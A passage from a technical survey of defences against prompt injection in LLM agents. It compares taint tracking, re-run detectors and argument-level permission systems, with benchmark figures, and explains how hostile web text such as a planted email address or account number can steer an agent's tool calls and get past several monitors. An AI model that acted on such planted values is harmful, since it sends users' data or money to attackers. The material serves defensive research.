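| AttriGuard | Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 7.3 | 85.6 → 76.3 | 23.7 |
| AgentSentry | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 78.4 → 76.3 | 2.1 |
| AgentSentry | Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 0.0 | 85.6 → 80.4 | 4.1 |

Each defence does best in its own developers' tests. The results differ partly because AgentDojo gained attack cases between these studies and the teams used different attacks. Zhang and colleagues also kept cases in which the attacker only wants to add a sentence to the agent's reply, such as praise for a hotel. AttriGuard doesn't examine replies, so these cases probably account for some of the attacks that got past it.

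But the two teams' results for MELON on Llama also differ on the attack types they both used, and AttriGuard interrupted about a quarter of harmless tasks when another team ran it. Operators should probably not rely on the developers' figures without testing the defence on their own models and tasks. That includes the figures for AgentSentry, which no other team in this table has checked. None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded against AgentSentry, but Zhang and colleagues calculate that the true success rate for attacks of the same kind could be as high as 0.39%.

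### Differences caused by chance

Comparing two runs assumes that the change in input explains the change in output, but language models can answer the same input differently. He et al. set their models to be as deterministic as possible and still saw occasional differences, which they attribute to providers sending requests to different machines or model configurations.

Random variation mostly hides attacks from MELON, which raises an alarm when two calls match. With AttriGuard, which raises an alarm when a call fails to reappear, it mostly creates false alarms, and more of them on longer tasks. If each harmless call had an independent 2% chance of failing the test, 18 calls would produce at least one false alarm about 30% of the time. He and colleagues mention as many as 18 calls for AgentDojo's travel tasks, and they attribute Llama's large loss of utility on those tasks to the model's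 instability over long sequences. They suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it. Running each version several times would average out some of the noise, but every repetition would take more compute.

### Harmless actions that need retrieved data

Even with a perfectly consistent model, outside text can strongly affect a legitimate action. A user who asks for a transfer to Alice without giving her account number expects the agent to look it up. The transfer then depends on the tool result, even though the user chose the recipient.

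Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, isolated this effect with 24 matched cases. In each, the agent takes the same authorised action with the same values, and only the source of one value changes, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. They scored the actions with a reconstruction of a method from CausalArmor, another defence. It removes the user's request and the outside text in turn, measures how much support the action loses each time, and calculates

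margin = support from the user − support from outside text.

A lower margin looks more like an attack. Suppose that removing the request lowers support for a transfer by 3 units and removing the tool result lowers it by 1, which gives a margin of 2. If the account number were in the tool result instead of the request, the same transfer might have drops of 2 and 4, for a margin of −2.

The margin fell in all 24 cases, whichever of the two models did the scoring. Replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as a transfer to someone else, also lowered the margin overall, so the signal responds to attacks, but the harmless move lowered it more on average. A threshold that avoided every false alarm in these cases missed most of the unauthorised actions.

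Actions often depend on outside text in ordinary tasks too. Ahad and colleagues examined 29 sensitive actions in harmless benchmark tasks. The user's request had more influence than the outside text in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the necessary value, and in 17% of cases where the agent had to look it up.

AttriGuard tries to avoid this problem by rewriting outside text instead of removing it, so the account number should still be there in the shadow run. Yet in constructed cases of the same kind, it blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, but the defence didn't separate the two groups. The judge blocked a larger share of the unauthorised calls that reached it, but 57.5% of all unauthorised calls passed before that stage, compared with 29.2% of authorised ones.

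These cases are deliberately hard, and the experimenters chose the unauthorised actions instead of waiting for an agent to be fooled. In a live test on 14 benchmark tasks where outside text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard reduced unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9% of runs. AttriGuard can therefore stop an agent that an instruction has diverted and still be unreliable for determining whether a given action was authorised.

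### The right tool with the wrong value

The hardest version of the running example is the page that merely lists the attacker's address as the colleague's.

In MELON's masked run, the model has no instruction to follow and makes no tool call, so the cache is empty and MELON lets the email through. AttriGuard's rewriting is designed to preserve facts, so it keeps the address. The model then copies that address into the same tool in the shadow run, and AttriGuard allows the call because the two calls match exactly. Rewriting that preserves information more faithfully lets false values through more reliably. Tests focused on altered arguments have found high failure rates for both defences.

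AgentSentry has the same gap. Its fixed prompt removes only text that tries to direct the agent, so an address in a contact list stays in. The original and cleaned runs are then identical, and the score is zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that replay can't establish whether a plausible value is true. In their test of tailored attacks, the two that got past AgentSentry both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact.

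AgentSentry checks where sensitive arguments came from only after an alarm, when it revises the agent's next action. Even then, it accepts a value that appears in the cleaned tool output, which would still contain the attacker's address.

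## Tracing where each tool argument came from

Text classifiers and re-runs both miss a page that lists the attacker's address as the colleague's. The address is suspicious only because the agent took it from a page that strangers can edit. Security engineers have long tracked where data comes from in ordinary programs, and several research teams have adapted the technique to agents.

### Taint tracking in ordinary software

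Taint tracking follows untrusted data through a program. The tracker marks data at its source, such as a web form, and passes the mark on to every value that the program computes from it. It then looks for the mark at each sink, an operation that can do damage, such as a database query. Take these three lines:

```
name = form["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = " + name
run(query)
```

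The form's text carries a mark, so name and query do too, and the tracker raises an alarm at the last line. If the program had validated the name first, the tracker would have removed the mark. For an operation that combines two values, the rule is

label(a + b) = label(a) ∪ label(b),

where a label is the set of sources behind a value. According to *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), researchers have studied flaws of this kind in C programs, operating-system kernels, web applications and firmware.

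In an agent, the sources are tools that return text strangers can write, and the sinks are tools with consequences, such as send_email. Tracking data from source to sink is difficult because it passes through a language model. A tracker can follow a value through a copy or an addition because those operations have known effects. For code it can't analyze, it needs a summary of which inputs affect which outputs. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng et al., 2026) points out that no such summary exists for an LLM call, because the model may copy an input, reword it, reduce it to a yes or no, or ignore it, depending on the rest of the prompt.

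Xu and colleagues measured how often each of these happens by collecting LLM calls from open-source Python programs, filling in plausible inputs and running them. Three LLMs then labelled how the input had affected the output in 8,119 input-output pairs, often giving a pair several labels. The output contained whole phrases from the input in 33.1% of pairs, a paraphrase in 13.6% and a translation in 3.2%. In 10.3%, the model had used the input to choose a category. The input had no visible effect on the output in only 7.0% of pairs.

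### Explicit and implicit flow

In an explicit flow, content from the source ends up in the tool call. The summary in the email body is an explicit flow from the web page, even if it shares no sentence with the page. An address the agent copies from the page into the recipient field is also an explicit flow.

In an implicit flow, the page affects which call the agent makes or which value it picks, but none of the page's content appears in the call. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the summary to whoever on the team handles the page's subject. The page is about tax, so the agent picks the tax adviser from the user's contacts. The address comes from a trusted list, but the email would have gone to someone else if the page had been about a different subject.

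Ordinary programs have implicit flows too. If a program sets a discount to 20 whenever a form field contains "gold", whoever fills in the form controls the discount, even though none of the form's text is copied into it. A tracker can handle this by marking every value that the program sets inside the "if" statement, because the condition is visible in the code. When an LLM makes a similar choice, the tracker has no line of code to inspect.

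Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, therefore define implicit flow by a comparison. Take the real run and an imagined one in which neutral text replaces the source. There is an implicit flow if none of the source's content appears in the call's arguments, and in the imagined run either

the call disappears, or its arguments change.

The email to the tax adviser counts as an implicit flow by this definition, although it is what the user wanted. Provenance shows only that a source affected a value, so a system needs separate rules for which sources may set which arguments.

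### Over-tainting

The cautious way to treat an LLM is to assume that everything in its context affects everything it writes:

label(output) = label(request) ∪ label(contacts) ∪ label(page).

Once the agent has fetched the page, every later call carries the page's label, even a correct email to the right colleague, a problem called over-tainting. A detector that blocks labeled calls would block every call the agent makes after it first reads outside text, so it could not tell attacks from ordinary work.

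Xu and colleagues measured the effect on 353 pairs of a prompt input and a dangerous operation in the same program. Three reviewers judged that in 110 pairs, an attacker who controlled the input could get content through the LLM to the operation. Marking every LLM output as tainted catches all 110 but also flags the other 243, so only 31.2% of the alarms are correct. CodeQL and Semgrep, two established code analysers, never treat an LLM's output as a source of tainted data, so they miss every flow that passes through a model.

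Their own method, PRISM, drops an input's mark only if the labels indicate that it left no trace in the output. A second LLM then reads the code to determine whether the output reaches the dangerous operation. With GPT-5.5 in this second role, PRISM caught 93.6% of the real flows, and 72.5% of its alarms were correct. That works out at about 39 false alarms among the 243 harmless pairs, or 16%. (The paper's discussion of errors mentions 17, which doesn't fit its own precision figure.)

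Most of the improvement must come from tracing the code, because only 30 of the 353 inputs were labeled "ignored". Inputs nearly always affect an LLM's output in some way, so checking whether an input had any effect does little to reduce over-tainting. For an agent, a useful tracker has to determine which part of the output an input affected. In the email example, the page's label belongs on the body, not the recipient.

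### Matching text

The simplest way to trace an argument is to search earlier tool outputs for its value. If a recipient's address appears on a web page the agent read but not in the user's request or contacts, the agent probably took it from the page. The search is fast and requires nothing from the model. It works well for addresses and account numbers, which an agent has to copy exactly.

It misses paraphrases, translations and all implicit flows. It also can't determine the source of a value that appears in two places, such as a colleague's address that is in both the contacts and the page. Very short values match by chance.

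Other methods keep a record of sources, and its reliability depends on who writes it. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between records logged by the surrounding software, records inferred afterwards by a person or model, and records declared by the agent itself. They consider the last kind the weakest. They also point out that more detailed logging doesn't reveal what influenced the agent. A log can show that the agent read a page before it sent an email, but not whether the email would have been different without the page.

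### Agent-Sentry: sources declared by the agent

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) has the agent declare the source of each tool argument. (This is unrelated to AgentSentry, which re-runs the agent.) The software adds instructions to the system prompt and extra fields to each tool. When the agent calls send_email, it must also state which earlier tool call or user message supplied each argument, and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software removes these fields before the tool runs. The operator must classify the tools in advance, for example listing the contacts lookup as trusted and the web page reader as untrusted.

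Each tool call then goes through up to three checks. The first uses either a small trained classifier or a set of rules. The classifier takes 17 numbers as input, such as the share of arguments that come from untrusted sources and the share that appear in the user's request, and outputs the probability that the call is malicious. It allows calls below 0.33, blocks those at 0.66 or above and passes the rest on. The second check looks up recipients, account numbers and similar values in a list from earlier harmless runs. The third is an LLM judge, which decides the remaining cases from the user's request, the proposed call, the declared sources and excerpts from the untrusted text.

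For the ordinary email, the agent should declare that it copied the recipient from the contacts and derived the body from the page. If it used the attacker's address, it should declare that it copied the recipient from the page instead. The first check relies on this difference.

The difference may not be decisive, because users also send agents to look up addresses on web pages. If the case reaches the judge, it must decide whether the value came from a passage containing instructions or one that describes something, such as a contact list. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that this criterion won't reliably stop a convincing fake invoice with the attacker's account number on it. The system can therefore correctly record the invoice as the source and still approve the payment.

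A more basic weakness is that the same LLM reads the page, chooses the arguments and labels their sources. If an injection has taken over the agent, those labels may be false, for example naming the user's request as the source of the attacker's address. The software therefore checks that any value labeled as copied from a trusted source appears there. It also searches the untrusted outputs for each value and treats sources it can't identify as untrusted. These checks should expose a false label on a copied address.

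These checks work less well when the agent has rewritten a value, because there is no exact text to compare. In an implicit flow, the agent's source label may even be correct. For example, an injected instruction can make the agent pick the wrong person from the user's contacts, and the agent can then correctly declare the contacts as its source. Sequeira and Iqbal write that the checks reduce but do not eliminate reliance on the agent's own reports, and they suggest using a separate model to track sources.

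The researchers tested Agent-Sentry on AgentDojo's four applications and three from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark. The original tasks produced only 126 harmless runs and 544 successful attacks, so they had an LLM write 757 more user tasks and added 3,734 rewordings. Combined with the benchmarks' existing attacks, these produced 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 successful attacks. They replayed the recorded runs through Agent-Sentry and counted a harmless run as a false alarm if it blocked any of the run's actions. The table gives the results as percentages.

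| Test | Classifier: attacks blocked | Classifier: harmless runs stopped | Rules: attacks blocked | Rules: harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger set, new user tasks | 96.8 | 3.6 | 95.3 | 10.7 |
| Original tasks, after training on the larger set | 90.9 | 35.6 | 95.0 | 20.9 |
| Original tasks, mostly trained on other original tasks | 91.2 | 30.9 | 93.2 | 12.9 |
| Original tasks, same runs for fitting and testing | – | – | 94.3 | 4.9 |

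False alarms rise sharply on the original tasks because many of those tasks require the agent to take sensitive values from a document. When a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file without giving an account number, the legitimate number has the file as its declared source, just as an attacker's would. In the larger set, most requests name at least one sensitive value. Sequeira and Iqbal consider such requests more realistic, but an operator whose users mostly leave these values to documents should expect results closer to the second and third rows.

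The paper's abstract reports the result in the last row. For that result, Sequeira and Iqbal fitted the rules to the same runs they tested them on, to match the knowledge of the benchmark built into rival systems' hand-written policies. The row above is a better guide to performance on unseen tasks.

Another limitation is that the detection rates in the first row don't show how well Agent-Sentry handles a new kind of attack. The researchers kept different wordings of a user task out of the training data, but the same attackers' goals could occur in both training and testing. The wording of an attack hardly mattered, though. Agent-Sentry blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks across three attack templates, while the text classifiers' rates varied more.

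Provenance improved speed more than accuracy. When the LLM judge handled every case in the larger set, it blocked 95.4% of attacks and stopped 2.0% of harmless runs, which was about as good as the full system. The judge still received the declared sources, so this wasn't a test without provenance. The full system sent only 3.1% of decisions to the judge, which also makes it less dependent on the judge's prompt. With an untuned prompt, the judge alone blocked only 75.5% of attacks and stopped 18.0% of harmless runs.

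### CaMeL and FIDES: labels kept outside the model

A program outside the model can keep the labels instead, so that a hijacked model can't change them. CaMeL divides the work between two LLMs. A planner receives the user's request but none of the tool outputs, and lays out which calls to make and where each value should go. An executor can then call tools only as the plan allows. For the email example, the plan might look like this:

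```
page = fetch(url)
address = look_up(contacts, colleague)
summary = summarise(page)
send_email(address, summary)
```

The software that runs the plan can attach a label to each variable, as a taint tracker would. It gives the summary the page's label, however the LLM words the summary, because the page was the input. It gives the address only the contacts' label. CaMeL avoids much of the over-tainting by giving each step only the data it needs.

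FIDES gives each value two labels as the agent runs and checks them against a policy before a tool call. The integrity label shows whether untrusted text could have influenced the value, and the confidentiality label shows who may see it. The body of the email would have low integrity because the page could have influenced it. If the agent had also used a private salary file to write the body, FIDES could block an outside recipient based on the confidentiality label.

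These labels can't be more precise than the steps they cover. If one LLM call receives both the page and the contacts and returns an address, the software has to give the address both labels. In the tax adviser example, this is correct and captures the implicit flow without inspecting the model. But if the LLM ignored the page and only looked up a name, the page's label may cause a false alarm. When the plan contains an "if" that depends on the page, the software also has to pass the condition's label on to whatever happens next, or it will miss the page's influence.

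Labels can disappear altogether in two ways. The operator might list a tool as trusted even though strangers can write to it. Or, as Cai and colleagues point out, an agent might save text from a page to long-term memory and use it days later, after the first session's labels are gone.

The planner also has to plan every step in advance. When Sequeira and Iqbal ran CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, it blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of harmless tasks. It completed none in the three AgentDyn applications because the planner couldn't turn those tasks into complete plans. The comparison with Agent-Sentry isn't quite fair to CaMeL, which had to solve the tasks with a small model from 2024, whereas Agent-Sentry only had to let through recorded runs in which an agent had already succeeded.

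### NeuroTaint: reconstruction from logs

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to trace where data came from after the agent has finished. It turns the log into a graph of tool calls and memory operations. It also stores labels beside anything the agent saves, so text from a web page still has its label when the agent retrieves it in a later session.

For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint looks for evidence that an untrusted source affected it. It starts with the cheapest test and continues only if it has found nothing:

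1. It searches the arguments for a random code that it had appended to the source's output.
2. It measures how much of the wording they share.
3. It compares their meaning, using embeddings.
4. It compares the arguments with small pieces of the source, because one relevant paragraph barely affects the embedding of a long page.
5. It gives an LLM the agent's history with neutral text in place of the source, and has it predict whether the agent would still make the same call.

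The second test uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of items that occurs in both texts in the same order:

overlap = |LCS(source, argument)| / min(|source|, |argument|).

The threshold is 0.15. If the threshold is applied to words, a 20-word argument would reach it when three of its words also occur in the source in the same order. The fifth test is for implicit flows. Unlike MELON and AttriGuard, NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent for this comparison.

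To test it, Cai and colleagues wrote TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, content or influence from an untrusted source is meant to reach a sink. The labels cover only this flow, not whether the action is harmful. They compared it with a simplified version of FIDES that treats a path from a source tool to a sink tool as strong evidence of a flow. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1-mini as the agents' model and counted it as flagged if the detector flagged at least three runs.

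| Scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by path check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a flow** | | | |
| Copied words or codes | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Small part of a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Rewording over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Transfer between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence on a choice only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| **Without a flow** | | | |
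| Source and sink both used, nothing carried over | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Clean runs | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Argument on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Argument the model could know from training | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint caught 93.5% of the flows with a false-positive rate of 8.0%. The path check caught 54.0% with a false-positive rate of 53.0%, which is no better than chance. Its 94 false alarms in the first row of harmless scenarios are examples of over-tainting. They are evidence against path checks, but not necessarily against the full FIDES, which tracks labels while the agent runs. The path check also flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and looks more like a problem with the set-up than a limit of the method.

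NeuroTaint's 8.0% false-positive rate comes mostly from one kind of scenario. It flagged all 14 harmless scenarios in which the argument and the source merely shared a topic, but only two of the other 186. An assistant that reads messages about a project and writes emails about the same project will constantly produce this kind of overlap, so NeuroTaint's false-positive rate there could be far above 8%. Cai and colleagues also had LLMs review the flagged cases and decide whether each action was unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also eight of the 187 real flows.

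The evaluation may favour NeuroTaint in two ways. First, the scenarios that contain a flow correspond closely to NeuroTaint's five tests. Second, the set-up uses a similarity threshold of 0.95 for what the paper describes as safe-control policies, and 0.60 for ordinary comparisons. If those policies belong to the harmless scenarios, the detector needed a closer match to flag a flow in exactly the cases where it should flag none. An operator couldn't arrange that without knowing in advance which cases were harmless.

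NeuroTaint caught only 54.7% of the flows when Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent, probably because the model refused many of the calls. The benchmark counted those scenarios as misses even though there was no flow to find, so the low score doesn't show that NeuroTaint works badly with stronger models.

On InjecAgent, the path check did almost as well as NeuroTaint. It caught 98.5% of the unsafe cases in the basic version, with no false alarms. A benchmark needs plenty of harmless runs that use both a source and a sink to reveal over-tainting.

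NeuroTaint adds about a quarter of a second per step. It examines runs that have already finished, so it can help an operator trace which page led to a suspicious email but can't prevent the email from being sent.

### Finding dangerous flows before deployment

Some applications are unsafe no matter what a page contains, for instance because they run any code the model writes. Developers can look for such flaws with static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats LLM output as the source. Its sinks are 236 functions that run commands, read or change files, query databases or send network requests.

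TaintP2X recognises LLM calls from a list of 49 standard interfaces and 48 found in third-party libraries, and uses an LLM to identify functions that developers have written to wrap them. It then traces each call's output through the program. Finally, an LLM discards paths that an attacker can't use, either because the prompt is fixed text or because the program validates the output properly.

TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities, while two earlier tools, LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, found 17 and 7. Both earlier tools often failed to set up the applications they needed to run. In 4,772 open-source repositories, TaintP2X reported 101 dangerous paths across 75 projects. Of those paths, 74 led to running code or commands and two to sending email. Developers have confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five. The other reports may also be correct, but too few have been confirmed to establish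 a false-positive rate.

TaintP2X marks the model's output as tainted whenever someone outside the program can influence the prompt, without trying to work out what the model does with its input. Over-tainting matters less here because a developer reviews each path once, whereas the same rule in a running agent would raise an alarm at every call. Xu and colleagues tested PRISM, which is more selective, on six vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. It flagged all six in the old code and none after the developers fixed them, though these twelve cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

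Static analysis is less useful for the email assistant. Text from web pages is supposed to reach send_email, so every correct version of the program contains that path. The code alone can't show whether the address in a particular email came from the user's contacts or from the page.

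## Checking whether a source was allowed to set an argument

A detector needs a rule about which sources may set which arguments, because provenance alone doesn't reveal an attack. In the running example, the web page is allowed to supply the email's body but not its recipient.

Ordinary access control checks whether the user has permission to do something, not whether the source of an argument was allowed to set it. Most users may email anyone, so an email to a recipient chosen by an attacker would pass the check. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) examines services that store data for many customers and check whether the user may see the customer named in a request. This check works when the user picks the customer. When an agent fills in the name, the choice depends on everything in the agent's context, including text that an attacker wrote. One successful injection can expose the data of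 every customer the user is entitled to see, not just the one the user was working on.

### Roles and trust levels in PACT

Fan and colleagues built PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), a monitor that checks each argument separately just before a tool runs. Every tool has a contract that gives each of its arguments one of six roles:

- target: where the action is directed, such as a recipient, a web address, an account or a file path
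- command: code or a query that the tool will execute
- credential: a password or an access key
- content: text that the tool merely carries, such as a message body or a report
- selector: a value that picks out an object, such as a filter
- control: a setting that changes what the tool does, such as permission to overwrite a file

Every value has one of four trust levels, in the order

trusted > user > tool output > external.

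Constants from the agent's own software have the highest trust level, followed by anything in the user's request, then results from internal tools, and finally external sources, which are web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside services. By default, a target must come from the user's request or a more trusted source, a credential needs the highest trust level, and content can come from an external source.

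PACT also records the set of sources behind each value and merges the sets as an ordinary taint tracker does. When the agent combines two values, the result takes the lower of the two trust levels:

trust(a + b) = min(trust(a), trust(b))

If the agent writes the email's body from both the user's request and the page, the body counts as external, no matter how little of the page it contains. Before the tool runs, PACT checks that each argument's trust level is high enough for its role and that the contract doesn't forbid any of the argument's sources. These checks give the following results for the email example.

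| Argument | Role | Lowest trust allowed | Ordinary email | Address taken from the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recipient | target | user | user: passes | external: fails |
| body | content | external | external: passes | external: passes |

PACT allows the ordinary email and blocks the one to the false address. Its rule doesn't depend on the page's wording, so it blocks the email whether the page ordered the agent to use that address or simply listed it.

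The list of forbidden sources can catch text that the trust levels miss. A tool's contract sets the trust level of whatever the tool returns, so text from a web page can rise from "external" to "tool output" after an internal tool reformats it. The page stays in the set of sources, though, so the contract can still forbid it. When Fan and colleagues removed this record of earlier sources in a controlled test, the share of attacks blocked fell from 100% to 80%, and harmless tasks were unaffected.

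The default levels can also block legitimate calls. Suppose the user gives only the colleague's name, and the agent looks up the address in the user's contacts. The address has the level "tool output", which is too low for a target, so PACT would block the correct email. To prevent this, the operator can give the contacts tool a higher level or name a trusted procedure that may certify the address. The certificate applies only to the roles it lists and doesn't erase the value's sources.

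### Why a single verdict on the whole call must fail

Some monitors ask only whether any part of a call came from an untrusted source, and then allow or block the whole call. Fan and colleagues prove that such a monitor must make a mistake on one of two emails:

- The recipient comes from the user and the body from the page.
- The recipient and the body both come from the page.

Each email contains something from the page, so the least trusted value in both has the same trust level, and the monitor must either block both or allow both, whatever the trust threshold. Blocking them stops a legitimate email, while allowing them sends the summary to the attacker. The emails can be distinguished only by the recipient's source, which this monitor doesn't check separately.

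The proof covers a narrower class of systems than the paper implies. Fan and colleagues count CaMeL and FIDES among the whole-call monitors. But according to *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), CaMeL attaches source labels to individual values, so a CaMeL policy could in principle treat a recipient differently from a body. The proof is a good reason to judge arguments separately, but it doesn't establish that PACT is better than either system.

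### PACT's results

Fan and colleagues first tested the rule with correct roles and perfect provenance. PACT made the right decision in all 17 scenarios, nine legitimate and eight attacks. Their version of CaMeL stopped all eight attacks but also six of the legitimate actions. Their version of FIDES stopped three attacks and three legitimate actions. PACT also made no errors on 50 further scenarios or on several sets of attacks.

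These results mostly confirm that the rule works as designed, since every scenario depends on the distinction that PACT draws, and with correct labels the rule can make few mistakes. The two rival systems were simplified reconstructions, meant to compare ways of enforcing a policy rather than the complete products.

A deployed monitor has to work out the roles and provenance of arguments itself. PACT assigns roles from the names and descriptions of a tool's arguments, and recovers provenance by matching text, applying rules and asking an LLM about unclear cases. On 20 real tools, it got roles right 87.1% of the time and provenance right 77.4% of the time. If these errors are independent, it gets both right for only about two-thirds of arguments.

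Fan and colleagues then ran this automatic version on AgentDojo with five models. They included CaMeL for comparison, and none of the 27 attacks succeeded against it on any model. Utility in the table means benign utility, in per cent.

| Model | Utility, no defence | Utility, CaMeL | Utility, PACT | Attacks resisted, no defence | Attacks resisted, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6 | 11.3 | 18.6 | 25 of 27 | 26 or 27 |
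| Qwen-plus | 60.8 | 29.9 | 45.4 | 24 of 27 | 26 or 27 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4 | 29.9 | 38.1 | 26 of 27 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4 | 28.9 | 42.3 | 26 of 27 | 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 30.9 | 46.4 | 24 of 27 | 27 |

For the first two models, the paper's text gives PACT's security as 96.3%, or 26 of 27 attacks, but its main table gives 100%. A further experiment also gives 96.3%, and its utility matches Qwen-turbo's, so the lower figure is probably right for at least that model.

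The paper's main claim concerns what it calls the three strongest models, the last three in the table. On these, PACT stopped every attack and kept 38.1% to 46.4% utility, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. (Qwen-plus, which isn't among the three, completed more tasks without a defence than any of them.)

The evidence on security is weak because this test had only 27 attack cases, whereas AgentDojo has several hundred. The undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of them, so PACT had only one to three attacks left to stop on each model. Even if an agent resisted all 27, the 95% interval for its true attack success rate would extend to about 12%. The evidence on utility is better because it comes from 97 tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 45 of them under PACT, 30 under CaMeL and 58 with no defence.

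The effect of labelling errors depends on which labels are wrong. Fan and colleagues tested this in a simulation by deliberately corrupting the roles. With 10% of the roles wrong at random, PACT still blocked 94.5% of attacks and kept 95.5% utility. Labelling every target as content reduced the share of attacks blocked to 40%, while labelling all content as targets reduced utility to 40%. At 87.1% accuracy, the errors could therefore be almost harmless if they are scattered, or serious if the software repeatedly mislabels one kind of recipient field as ordinary text.

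### Permissions that depend on the request

PACT's contracts are attached to tools and stay the same across tasks. But a user might ask the agent to send the summary to the contact address printed on the page. For that task, the page should be allowed to set the recipient, but a fixed rule would block it. Several newer systems therefore work out permissions from each request.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph. Its planning model reads the user's request and the list of tools, but not the tools' output. For each sensitive argument, the planning model specifies which tools' output may supply the value. Suppose a user wants to book a flight and a hotel. The plan requires the flight code to come from the flight search. If a hotel listing contains an attacker's flight code and the agent tries to book that flight, AuthGraph searches for the code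 only in the flight results, doesn't find it, and blocks the booking.

The attacker can't influence permissions that the planner wrote before it read any outside text. This protection is weaker when a task depends on what the agent finds, as in "reply to the urgent emails". The planner then has to read the emails to extend its plan, although it can only add tools from a list it made in advance.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph lowered the attack success rate from 40% to 1% and benign utility from 79% to 76%. Without the argument check, 18% of attacks succeeded. The check lowered utility by only one percentage point, so it was well worth including. However, part of it is more like a text detector than a provenance check. When the text search finds no match, an LLM judge decides, and it is prompted to provide an injected instruction as evidence.

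ToolFence ties permissions to values as well as sources. If a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, the permission covers one payment of that amount to an account that appears in that bill. A program without an LLM compares each proposed call with the permission. An LLM reviews only calls that the original permissions didn't anticipate.

Li, Cao and Xiao also sorted AgentDojo's attacks by whether they need a tool outside the user's task. In their version of the benchmark, 524 cases need such a tool, and only 85 use the expected tool with a wrong argument. A defence can therefore do very well on AgentDojo by checking little more than tool names. On Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate against ToolFence rose from 5.1% to 24.0% when Li and colleagues removed the argument check, while utility under attack barely changed, from 44.3% to 45.0%.

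### PACE and the problem of blocking too much

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines argument permissions with a broader check on influence. This check builds a graph of how data has moved through the agent's tools and looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to a call with a potentially harmful effect. If it finds one, it proposes cutting it, usually by blocking the call.

The effect check lists each effect the call would have, including the operation, what it acts on, how lasting the effect is and which arguments determine it. PACE compares these effects with permissions that it derives from the user's request. The permissions limit the purpose, the arguments, the number of uses and the time. The recipient argument determines where the summary is sent, so a permission to email the colleague wouldn't cover the attacker's address.

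Li and colleagues tested the system's parts separately on 1,167 cases with the open model Qwen-3.8-27B. The table gives the results for the AgentDojo cases as percentages. The complete system also includes a component that adjusts or repairs calls.

| Version | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4 | 76.8 |
| Influence check only | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| Effect check only | 0.0 | 64.6 |
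| Complete system | 0.0 | 67.2 |

The influence check stops attacks by stopping most calls. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, it proposed to intervene in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls (88%). This is the same over-tainting problem, in an agent that constantly reads outside text. The complete system recovers utility by letting the effect check overrule the influence check when the user's request authorises the call. On a third benchmark, which attacks a personal assistant, 31.0% of attacks succeeded against the influence check alone and none succeeded against the effect check alone. Most of the protection in these tests therefore came from the effect check, which compares the call with the user's request.

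On eight full benchmarks with three model families, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. Benign utility fell by at most three percentage points on these benchmarks, but it fell from 66.7% to 33.3% on the AgentDyn cases in the smaller test.

PACE's formal guarantees also don't fully cover these results, because they apply to a strict version that keeps every cut in place and checks the final form of each call. The experiments used a more permissive version, which can restore blocked calls and apply repairs without a second check. The low attack rates were measured on known benchmarks and aren't proven limits for the tested version.

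### AuthorityFlow's two tests

Most attacks in these evaluations try to make the agent do something extra. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead studies data-flow attacks, which change only an argument's value, and calls them parameter poisoning. The attacker can write emails, reviews and notes on transactions, but can't change the user's request, the tools or protected records such as a bank's list of payees.

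Their defence, AuthorityFlow, works in four steps:

1. It divides each tool output into passages that come from the same kind of author, and rates each one as high, low or unknown authority. A bank record might contain an account number that the bank maintains and a note that the sender typed, which would get different ratings. A passage can't raise its own rating by claiming to be official.
2. It uses the request and the tool descriptions to decide which passages may support which facts, and fixes these decisions before it examines any proposed value.
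3. When the agent proposes a call, it works out which facts each important argument depends on and finds the evidence for them.
4. It applies two tests to each fact.

With f for a fact and E for the evidence behind it, the fact is valid only if

support(E, f) = 1 and authorised(E, f) = 1.

The support test checks whether the evidence implies the fact, regardless of who wrote the evidence. The authorisation test checks whether every source of that evidence was allowed to settle the fact in this task. The tool call goes ahead only if every fact behind every important argument passes both tests.

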